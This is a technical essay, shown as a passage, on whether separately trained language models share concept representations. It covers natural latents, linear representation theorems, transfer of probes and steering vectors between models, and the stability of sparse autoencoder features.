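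The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one of the observables. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. If these errors are at most ε_red and ε_med, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about R.

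Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch may have a different median if the coin is nearly fair. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits because the first batch gives its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

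The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even if we already know that both batches came up mostly heads, seeing 950 heads in the first makes a very high count likely in the second. The theorem still applies, because it only requires R to be redundant.

### When Alice's concept must translate into Bob's

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if her latent mediates, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, and therefore natural.

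One direction of the proof follows from the theorem about mediators, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold in this case too, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

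It also follows that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in that every other mediator contains its information, and the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they do not prove, is that this is why many kinds of learner might come to use natural latents. A system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel would tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one with unreliable inputs would tend to track whatever those inputs have in common. The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains Alice's, not that anyone could easily extract it.

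### How fragile natural latents are

Exact natural latents rarely exist. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates the two conditions to two older measures of shared information. A latent with zero mediation error must hold at least the Wyner common information, and one with zero redundancy error can hold at most the Gács–Körner common information. An exact natural latent requires these two quantities to be equal, and for most distributions they are not. The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), adds that one percent noise is enough to break the equality.

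Noise can make every combination of X₁ and X₂ possible, even if very unlikely. If r₁(X₁) has to equal r₂(X₂) in every combination, both functions must be constant. A language model likewise gives some tiny probability to a text that begins in French and ends in English, so even the language of a text isn't exactly redundant over its beginning and end. Only approximate natural latents are therefore of interest for language models.

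The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which they don't. Let X₁ be a million bits sent through a channel and X₂ the million bits that come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so her natural latent is the whole message. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs random bits, so his natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits.

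Two language models can easily diverge by 50 bits. If one model's predictions diverge from the other's by an average of 0.05 bits per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token document is 50 bits. So a small KL divergence is not enough for either theory. It allows very different embeddings, as Nielsen and colleagues found, and it also allows very different natural latents.

An addition to the essay partly fixes this problem. It constructs a particular latent by resampling each observable given the others, and proves that close distributions give similar latents of this kind. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and the essay calls it mediocre. One reader questioned whether the example is a problem at all, since Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel, and two models trained on somewhat different text might not differ in that way.

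### Comparing the two theories

| | Identifiability theorem | Translatability theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the learners must agree on | The probability of every token after every context | The joint probabilities of two chosen observables |
| What form their models take | Scores are dot products of vectors | Any latent variable that mediates |
| Conclusion | One model's vectors are a matrix times the other's | Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, perhaps a nonlinear one |
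| Where it applies | Any distribution, given diversity | Only where a natural latent exists |
| Which variables it picks out | None | The natural latent |

An identifiable direction would have to pass the tests in the right-hand column to count as a natural abstraction. We start with the embedding itself, taking the context as X₁ and the next token as X₂.

The embedding f(x) passes the mediation test because the model's output probabilities depend on the context only through f(x). Under the model's own distribution, once f(x) is known, the rest of the context gives no further information about the next token. The embedding also passes half of the redundancy test, because the model computes f(x) from the context.

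f(x) fails the other condition badly, because it can't be recovered from the next token alone. That would mean working out the embedding of the preceding text from, say, the word "the". One token from a list of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits, and embeddings distinguish far more than 32,000 contexts. So f(x) is a mediator but not a natural latent, which means that an identifiable representation need not be a natural latent.

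The theories are closer than this suggests, though. Suppose Bob's latent has to be a summary of the context, so that he can't use the next token. If his summary mediates, then any two contexts with the same summary have the same next-token probabilities. Under diversity, those probabilities determine f(x), so f(x) is a function of every summary that mediates. Identifiability therefore guarantees a kind of translatability when Bob is restricted in this way, and the translation is linear if his summary is also the embedding of a next-token predictor. But the guarantee covers all information that helps predict the next token, whether it comes from the subject of the text or from a rule about commas.

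A single concept direction also fails to be a natural latent between a context and its next token. Language is an example. The context nearly always reveals its language, but the next token might be a number or a full stop, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails too, because the rest of the context still helps a lot in predicting the next token once the language is known.

### Two halves of a document

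A fairer test uses larger observables, such as the first half of a document as X₁ and the second half as X₂. This is close to an example in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, where Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, and the intended natural latent is what's in the room.

The language of the document is recoverable from each half, so it is very nearly redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because the halves also share a topic. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of English and French documents, and in each language half are about football and half about cookery. Language and topic can both be recovered from either half of a document, and the halves have nothing else in common. The halves share two bits, one for language and one for topic. Language alone has no redundancy error but a mediation error of one bit. The natural latent is the combination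 of language and topic.

In real documents, the halves also share an author, a style, a more specific subject and perhaps a cast of characters. Adding these to the combination brings it closer to mediating between the halves, but makes the whole combination harder to recover from either half alone.

| Candidate variable | Does each half reveal it? | Does it explain everything the halves share? |
|---|---|---|
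| Language | Nearly always | No |
| British or American spelling | Usually | No |
| Language, topic, author, style and so on | Less reliably as the list grows | More nearly as the list grows |
| The exact text of the first half | No | Yes |

Language is therefore not a natural latent over the two halves, but the theorem about mediators still implies that any variable that explains everything the halves share must determine the language. This may be enough to find a human concept inside an AI system, because the concept only has to be redundant, as long as the system's own latent variables mediate.

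In a transformer, however, the vectors stored for every position in the first half mediate between the halves, because the model uses all of them to write the second. The vector f(x) is just the one that predicts the next token. So the theorem guarantees that the stored vectors together determine the language, but not that f(x) does, or that any of the vectors represent the language as a direction.

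Whether a text uses British or American spelling passes the test in the same way that its language does. A long enough half of the text will contain a word like "colour" or "organize", so spelling is nearly redundant, and any mediator must nearly determine it. But the difference is a human convention that need not be part of what the text describes, and a system that learned about the world from photographs of landscapes would have no use for it.

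Whether a direction is a natural latent depends on the choice of observables. In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the general statistical properties of dogs are approximately a natural latent between two random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Each set is large enough to reveal the properties, and the sets are roughly independent given those properties. By the same argument, the general statistical properties of British web pages, including their spelling, would be approximately a natural latent between two large random sets of those pages. To argue that a concept is a feature of the world and not just of writing, one would need observables that aren't text.

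### How to measure the two errors in a real model

Redundancy is the easier condition to check. A researcher would split many labelled documents in half, run the halves through the model separately, and fit one linear probe to the first halves and another to the second halves. A probe's average log loss on new documents, in bits, is an upper limit on the redundancy error, because no predictor's average loss can be lower than the true uncertainty. A high loss does not prove that the error is high, since the information might be encoded nonlinearly.

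To check whether language mediates, the researcher would compare two probabilities that the model gives to the second half of a document. One is its probability after the actual first half. The other is its average probability after first halves taken from many other documents in the same language. The log of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over documents, estimates the mediation error. For the football and cookery documents, this would be one bit. With real documents, the second probability would depend heavily on the rare substitutes that happened to fit the original topic, so a reliable estimate would need very many substitutes.

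Both measurements are also worth repeating with different mixtures of sources, such as news, fiction and scientific papers, to rule out variables that look natural only because of one source. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural...* (2024) reports a theorem that if a latent stays approximately natural when the proportions in a mixture change, it is approximately natural over each source separately.

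### Theories that start from concepts

Another group of theorems describes how a trained model represents concepts, assuming that those concepts generate the text. The accompanying experiments test for linear structure and don't measure mediation error or redundancy error. But this work connects concepts to vectors, which the theory of natural latents doesn't do.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes each token by a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. The model has to learn how likely each open concept is, given the settled ones. The paper assumes that the values of all the concepts can be recovered from the token, but they usually can't all be recovered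 from the context.

Jiang and colleagues prove linearity in two ways. In the first proof, they assume that in every context that leaves a concept open, the model gives the same odds for that concept, whatever values the other concepts have. The unembedding differences for the concept, such as "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman", are then parallel in the space spanned by those contexts' embeddings. This assumption holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong one for real language.

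The second proof is about training. When a context determines a concept's value, tokens with the wrong value should have zero probability, which a model can approach only by pushing scores further and further apart. Under gradient descent, the standard training method, this acts like a classification problem whose solution is the direction that separates the two values by the widest margin. All the unembedding differences for the concept turn towards that direction, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1. If the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the embedding differences turn towards it too. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept at a time.

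This result offers one reason why separately trained models might share angles even though the output distribution doesn't fix them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training small models on data generated from three to seven concepts with random dependencies. The average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. Unembedding differences for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts were related in the data.

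Jiang and colleagues compared embedding differences between translated sentences with unembedding differences between translated words in LLaMA-2. The French–Spanish sentence direction aligned better with the French–Spanish word direction than with the directions of unrelated concepts, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. They attribute this to the complexity of real language and note that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

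The simulations count against the natural abstraction hypothesis in one respect. The models represented the concepts linearly even though the concepts were random variables that didn't correspond to anything in the world. So linear structure may reflect how gradient descent stores any distinction the tokens carry, whether or not it is natural. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) provides similar evidence from images. The researchers trained small image networks to recognise shape and colour while other features, such as size and wall colour, varied at random. A score for linear structure, which they call abstraction, was higher in deeper networks and in networks with smaller initial weights. The data were the same in each case, so the differences came from the networks' depth and initial weights.

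### Linear recovery of assumed concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, drop the requirement that a token reveal all the concepts. They assume that a combination of concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) · p(y | c) · p(c), with the sum running over all combinations c.

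Under this formula, x and y are independent given c by assumption, so c is a mediator. But c need not be redundant. Liu and colleagues assume that one can nearly recover c from the context and the next token together, but redundancy would require recovering it from each one alone.

Their theorem concerns the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the context. The derivation takes four steps.

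1. If the model has learned the true probabilities, f(x)·g(y) equals log p(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the context.
2. Since c mediates, p(y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | c) / p(c | x, y). Take logs and average over the combinations c, weighting each by p(c | y).
3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀, so that the term depending only on the context cancels. The left side is then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The right side is a weighted sum of the log posteriors, plus a constant, minus a remainder that involves p(c | x, y).
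4. Collect enough of these equations to solve for f(x), as in the identifiability proof.

The result is

f(x) = A·[log p(c | x)] + b − remainder,

where the bracket lists the log posteriors of all the combinations, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If the remainder is negligible, the embedding is a linear function of the log posteriors. Suppose two contexts differ in only one yes-or-no concept and each of them nearly settles the values of all the concepts. The difference between their embeddings then lies along a direction that belongs to that concept, and a linear probe can read the concept off. This would explain offsets, steering vectors and probes with a single matrix.

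The weak point is the remainder, which Liu and colleagues treat as zero when x and y together determine c exactly. But the sum then includes logarithms of zero for the combinations that x and y rule out. The proof works if the token alone also rules them out, which brings back Jiang and colleagues' stronger assumption. In the approximate case, Liu and colleagues require that the tokens used in step 4 carry nearly the same information about the concepts. This requirement is in tension with using the differences between those tokens to solve for f(x), and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice.

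The matrix A also generally can't be inverted. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so in a model with 4,000 dimensions many different posteriors have the same embedding. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the transformation invertible, but the full paper's abstract omits the word.

### Assuming the concepts and finding them

Even if the theorem is correct as stated, it describes only what follows if certain concepts generated the text, and almost anything can count as such a concept. For example, let c be the next token. The formula for p(x, y) then holds for any text, since x and y are trivially independent given y. The log posteriors are the log probabilities of the next token, and the theorem implies that f(x) is a linear function of them. That is true of every next-token predictor that satisfies diversity, including one trained on gibberish.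 The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish "male or female" from "the next token is *the*" as a concept behind the text. Requiring redundancy would exclude the next token, since one can't usually work it out from the context, but Liu and colleagues don't assume redundancy.

So the case for human concepts has to come from the experiments. In simulations built from known concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts. This held for several kinds of random dependence between the concepts, which shows that the theory describes training reasonably well when its assumptions are true.

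Nobody has a list of the concepts behind the text for real models, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem instead. They took 27 yes-or-no concepts from Park and colleagues, and for each one computed an offset and trained a linear probe. The dot product of each probe with its own concept's offset should be one, and its dot products with the other 26 offsets should be near zero. They report roughly this pattern in the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families, and in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

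The test could have failed, so it is some evidence that these concepts have separate linear representations. But it isn't very demanding, because a probe trained on a handful of word pairs in thousands of dimensions will tend to line up with the offset between the two groups of words, and unrelated directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues also rescaled the offsets and probe weights before multiplying them. Without rescaling, the dot product of an offset and a probe is the same in all linearly equivalent models. If the rescaling gives each vector a length of one, the entries become cosines, which can differ between such models. A useful control would be to repeat the test with randomly paired words and see how much of the pattern remains.

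They also tried to find the concepts without labels, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained four kinds on three sizes of Pythia and looked for the feature that best matched each of the 27 concepts. The average correlation between the best feature and the probe's estimate of the concept was below 0.8 for every kind, where 1 would be a perfect match. The concept directions therefore seem to stand out only partly when no one has chosen word pairs to identify them.

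The choice of concepts limits what any of these tests can show about the world. Many of the 27 concepts are relations between verb forms, such as the base form and the past tense, and several others are pairs of languages, such as French and Spanish. They are convenient because people can easily find pairs of words that differ only in the chosen concept. But they are features of how people write, so a perfect result on all 27 would provide little evidence about whether a learner that never read human text would have the same concepts.

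## Moving concept directions between separately trained models

The identifiability theorem applies to models with the same output distribution, which separately trained models don't have. Researchers can still test whether these models share directions. They find a concept direction in one model, use a fitted map to carry it into another, and check whether it still works there. The test can also be used on models with different tokens and dimensions, and at the middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

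### How the experiment works

Call the two models A and B. The experiment has four steps.

1. Run the same neutral texts through both models and record the internal vectors h_A(x) and h_B(x) for each text x. "Neutral" means that nobody has chosen or labelled the texts with the concept in mind.
2. Fit a linear map between the two sets of vectors, h_B(x) ≈ M h_A(x) + b, by choosing the matrix M and the constant b that make the squared error small.
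3. Find a concept direction in A with labelled texts, and carry it through the map.
4. Use the carried direction in B, either as a probe on new labelled texts or as a steering vector, and compare it with a native direction, meaning one found in B itself.

If model B's vectors were exactly an invertible matrix times model A's, a direction moved from A to B would have the same effect in both. The experiment measures how far real models fall short of this.

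### Why a probe and a steering vector need different rules

Offsets and probe weights transform differently, both when one model's coordinates change and when a map takes one model's vectors to another's. Adding v to model A's vector h_A changes the corresponding vector in model B from M h_A + b to M(h_A + v) + b, a difference of Mv. The matrix M therefore maps steering vectors from A to B.

To use A's probe on B, one has to translate B's vectors back into A's space and score them there. This takes a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score is then

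w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher. The transpose of the reverse map N therefore converts a probe for one model into a probe for the other. If N were the exact inverse of M, its transpose would again be the inverse transpose of M. But a matrix between spaces of different dimensions has no inverse, so researchers fit N separately.

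The two rules can give very different directions. In the earlier example, where the map multiplies the first coordinate by ten, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) as a steering vector and (0.1, 1) as a probe, which are about 79 degrees apart. If (10, 1) were used as the probe, the score would depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. The rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself.

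### Transfer within one model family

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between different sizes of Llama 3 and between different sizes of GPT-2. They fitted the map between each pair of models on unembeddings instead of texts. Models in the same family have the same tokenizer, so each token has an unembedding in both models. They used the pairs of unembeddings for 100,000 random tokens.

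For Llama 3, they used steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and short-sightedness. Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For example, the short-sighted answer to one question was to take a million dollars today over a billion dollars a year from now. They transferred vectors from the one- and three-billion-parameter models to the eight-billion-parameter model and measured how the probability of the answer showing the behaviour changed with steering strength. In most cases, the curves were similar to those for native vectors, which were computed in the larger model itself. In GPT-2, they subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Transferred vectors mostly reduced toxicity about as much as native ones.

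The method's success is a little surprising, because unembeddings transform like probes, not like steering vectors. In the four-token example above, a map fitted on unembeddings would give the wrong steering vector. The method should work only if the map is close to a rotation, perhaps with a uniform change of scale.

Lee and colleagues have separate evidence that this is roughly true. They computed the cosine between the vectors for every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model. The cosines correlated strongly between most models of the same family, though Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception. The output distribution doesn't determine these angles, so the agreement probably comes from the training method or the architecture.

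The results for the smaller Llama models may have a simpler explanation. Meta has said that it made the one- and three-billion-parameter models partly by pruning the eight-billion-parameter one, so they are not really separate training runs. Lee and colleagues also assume that the models in each family were trained on largely the same data. The toxicity result would be stronger with a random vector for comparison, since almost any large disturbance might make a model's text less toxic.

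Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results for transfer within families in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushed the two maps towards being each other's inverse, and used both of the rules above. In one test, they ran text through the first part of a small model, mapped the internal vector into a larger model and had the larger model finish the prediction. The prediction loss (lower is better) was 3.08 from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The loss was 3.28 from the two-billion- to the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, worse than either model alone.

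They also tested whether steering vectors that change the language of a reply transfer between those two Gemma models. For some European languages, the transferred vector worked almost as well as the target model's own, but for others it hardly worked. Transfer can therefore work poorly even for a concept as clear as the language of a text, and even between models that share a developer, a tokenizer and training data.

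### Transfer between developers

Models from different companies are a harder test. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) transferred concepts from Gemma 2 to GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Mistral's Ministral and Meta's Llama 3.1. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma's vectors, which is a network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A feature is one of these directions together with the weights that detect it.

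The Gemma autoencoder has about 16,000 features, with descriptions that other software generated. Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on 500,000 passages of general text. For each passage, they kept only the highest value that each feature or coordinate reached, rather than matching positions within the passage, because the models split text into different tokens.

To compare carried and native steering, they generated between 136 and 171 example texts for each of ten concepts, such as gardening, video games, and dogs and cats. From these texts they computed one steering vector directly in Llama. They computed another using Gemma's features and carried it into Llama. A separate language model judged whether Llama's output expressed the concept. A score of 0 below means the output expressed the concept no more often than without steering, and 100 means it always did.

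| Llama layer | Native vector | Carried by rotation-type map | Carried by free regression | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

Averaged over the layers, the best vectors carried from Gemma to Llama score 32.2 and Llama's own vectors score 37.8, so the transfer preserves about 85% of the effect. This depends heavily on the choice of map, and free regression preserves almost none of it.

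*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) moved both probes and steering vectors between the same models, so the two can be compared directly. The study used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), and fitted maps in each direction on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. Its main concepts were whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

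For steering, they used the difference between the average vectors of the positive and negative examples. For probing, they adjusted this difference for how much the vectors vary within each group. A direction in which positive reviews differ a lot from one another is a poor guide to whether a review is positive, so it gets less weight. The adjustment matters even within a single model. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the plain difference did when both were applied at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally.

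They measured a probe by the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. Across the six ordered pairs of models, the table gives the share of the native probe's advantage over guessing that a carried probe kept, and the share of the native steering effect that a carried steering vector kept. The third concept, "unknown", is whether a model fails to answer a factual question correctly in six attempts. Steering towards it makes the model decline to answer more often.

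| Concept | Kept by carried probes | Kept by carried steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

So probes seem to transfer better than steering vectors, but the gap is smaller than it looks. The native probes for truthfulness and sentiment are nearly perfect, and a probe that good can lose a third of the separation between the groups while keeping about 85% of its advantage over guessing. Measured by separation, transferred probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine of the twelve pairs for these two concepts, down from eleven when measured by advantage over guessing. Under the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve pairs were inconclusive. The pairs also amount to fewer than twelve independent tests, because they involve only three models and an oddity in one model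 affects eight pairs.

Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They accounted for 48–70% of the variation in the target model's vectors on new Wikipedia text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Repeating the experiment with more varied neutral text would show whether the loss shrinks.

### What a successful transfer shows

A map with enough adjustable numbers can line up almost any two sets of vectors. A map from Llama 3.1's 4,096-dimensional vectors has 4,097 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the target. With fewer texts than that, it could usually match the vectors perfectly even if each text's vector in A were paired with a different text's vector in B. With 12,800 texts and no penalty on large weights, it would still account for about a third of the variation in pure noise, though only on the texts used to fit it. A good fit on those texts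 is therefore poor evidence, and the controls below matter more.

*Held-out concepts.* Sadeghi and Becker fitted their map on Wikipedia sentences, Puri and colleagues on general text, and Lee and colleagues on a list of tokens. Fitting on labelled examples of truth and falsehood instead could have produced a map that matched the two models on that distinction and on little else.

*Shuffled pairs.* A researcher could shuffle the pairing between vectors in A and B, then refit the map. If carried directions still worked, the correspondence between the texts could not be the reason. None of the three studies lists this control, though it would take little work to add. Sadeghi and Becker instead shuffled the labels on the concept texts in A. In ten of the twelve pairs, the carried direction lay closer to B's own direction with real labels than with shuffled ones.

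The shuffled labels also show that a high cosine can mean little. In one pair, 5% of the meaningless directions had a cosine of 0.66 or more with B's real direction. A direction can also steer a model well despite a low cosine. When Sadeghi and Becker carried the sentiment direction into Gemma from the other two models, its cosines with Gemma's own were −0.17 and −0.02, yet it steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as Gemma's own did.

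In Puri and colleagues' test, random directions scored about 2 or 3 at every layer, far below the directions carried over from another model. The size of the push alone therefore does not explain the change in the model's output.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the details of the map matter by swapping the rules for probes and steering vectors. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of the native advantage. Steering vectors carried out of Gemma by the probe rule had almost no effect, or a slight effect in the wrong direction. Swapping the rules did less damage between Llama and Qwen.

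Allowing only rotations between two models is a much stricter test than allowing any linear map. A rotation can't stretch or skew a space, so it can match the models only if their vectors already form similar shapes. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, rotation-type maps transferred probes about as well as unrestricted linear maps in ten of twelve pairs, and worse in the two that transferred sentiment into Gemma. They didn't test steering with rotation-type maps.

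In another test, Puri and colleagues' rotation-type map easily beat free regression. Each method had to use texts about a concept to pick out the matching Llama feature from 454 candidates. The rotation-type map nearly always ranked the right one first. Free regression did well with 10,000 passages but fell almost to chance with 500,000. This may be because it had no penalty on large weights, which can become extreme when there are thousands of rarely active features. Sadeghi and Becker's free maps, which were fitted with a penalty, worked.

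The rotation-type map may therefore have outperformed its rival as much because the rival was weak as because the two spaces share angles. The map also reduced about 16,000 features to a few thousand coordinates, and no map can preserve every angle while discarding most of the dimensions. I put more weight on the rotations between the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, because those spaces have similar numbers of dimensions.

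Together, the controls make it hard to dismiss transfer as an artefact of flexible maps. Models from different companies, with different tokenizers, represent some of the same distinctions in ways that one linear map can match. The companies haven't published their full training data, but they all draw heavily on public web text, so the overlap is probably large. The experiments therefore don't show whether the models share these representations because their data describes the same world or because they trained on much of the same text.

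Transfer experiments also leave the choice of concept to the researcher, who might look for truthfulness in model A and use the map to find its counterpart in model B. But the map, like any matrix, also carries over blends of concepts. Transfer shows that the two spaces correspond, which similarity scores for whole models are also meant to measure. It doesn't show that truthfulness is more special in either model than a blend of truthfulness and sentiment.

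### Whether individual directions recur

Identification up to a matrix doesn't pick out preferred axes, but sparsity might. For example, if most texts are about either chess or cookery and few are about both, the texts' vectors lie mostly along two lines. An autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time will then do better with a chess feature and a cookery feature than with two blends. If sparsity does single out one set of directions, autoencoders should find the same set every time.

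Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this in the most favourable setting. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximise total similarity, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

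In Pythia, a small research model with 160 million parameters, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3, which has eight billion parameters, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. These often had clear meanings, so a single run misses many interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap, and using more features per autoencoder reduced it. An older type of autoencoder, which penalizes the total activity of the features instead of fixing how many may be active, gave more stable results.

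Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. Their mathematical explanation is that the training problem has many local optima, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful reading. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and asked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near the average. Most came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group came back in almost none. (They compared only the directions that rebuild the vector, and used a different model, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.)

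Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable features. The stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broad areas of meaning. Removing a set of unstable features also damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, although the two sets were about equally active overall.

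Although the unstable features don't recur individually, together they occupy much the same region of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that the runs often use different axes for the same subspace. On the circle of weekdays, for example, one run might lay its features along Monday and Thursday and another along Tuesday and Friday, and both would describe the same plane. In a simulation with known features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. In GPT-2, however, the shared region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding it again in another run is a fairly weak form of agreement.

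Some of the instability may come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on vectors from 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The small-sample autoencoders rebuilt the model's vectors nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the same features. But too little data can't explain all of the instability, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and still found only 42% of features in common.

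Ghosh and colleagues also prove that with enough data the features of the two autoencoders will match. The proof has to assume that training succeeds and that all the best solutions contain the same features, possibly in a different order. The second assumption is itself the claim in doubt, and they say explicitly that good statistics alone can't establish it.

Another obstacle to finding the same features in two language models is that autoencoders learn by minimizing squared error, which depends on lengths. If one of two linearly equivalent models had a stretched coordinate, its autoencoder would use more of its features for that coordinate. Two models could therefore behave identically and still yield different features, unless their angles and relative lengths also agreed. This is true even though an invertible matrix M preserves sparsity: if h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, then Mh = x₁MW₁ + x₂MW₂,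 with the same two features active to the same degree.

The best candidates for natural abstractions in this work are the features that appear in nearly every run, since they carry most of the information and tend to concern meaning more than spelling. But each run used only one language model. Ghosh and colleagues cite Michael Lan and co-workers, who found that the features of different models span similar spaces. This is again a similarity between whole spaces, so it doesn't show whether the stable features of one model are also the stable features of another.

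## Measuring the overall similarity of models against chance

Transferring a single direction between models tests one concept, but researchers can also score how similar two models are overall. The best-known claim based on such scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and better models recover more of those events.

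### What Huh and colleagues measured

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares how two models represent the same inputs, such as 1,000 photographs. Each photograph gets two lists, one per model, of the ten other photographs whose vectors are closest to its own. The score is the fraction of each list that the two models have in common, averaged over all the photographs, and ranges from 0 to 1. The models' vectors can have different dimensions, because each list uses distances within only one model.

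Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models in this way. Models that did well on a standard set of image tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. But 56 of the 78 learned from special image collections, many of them synthetic, so the weak models may disagree partly because their training images had little in common.

They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated lists of ten from 1,023 items would share about 0.1 items on average, a score of 0.01. The agreement is therefore far above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

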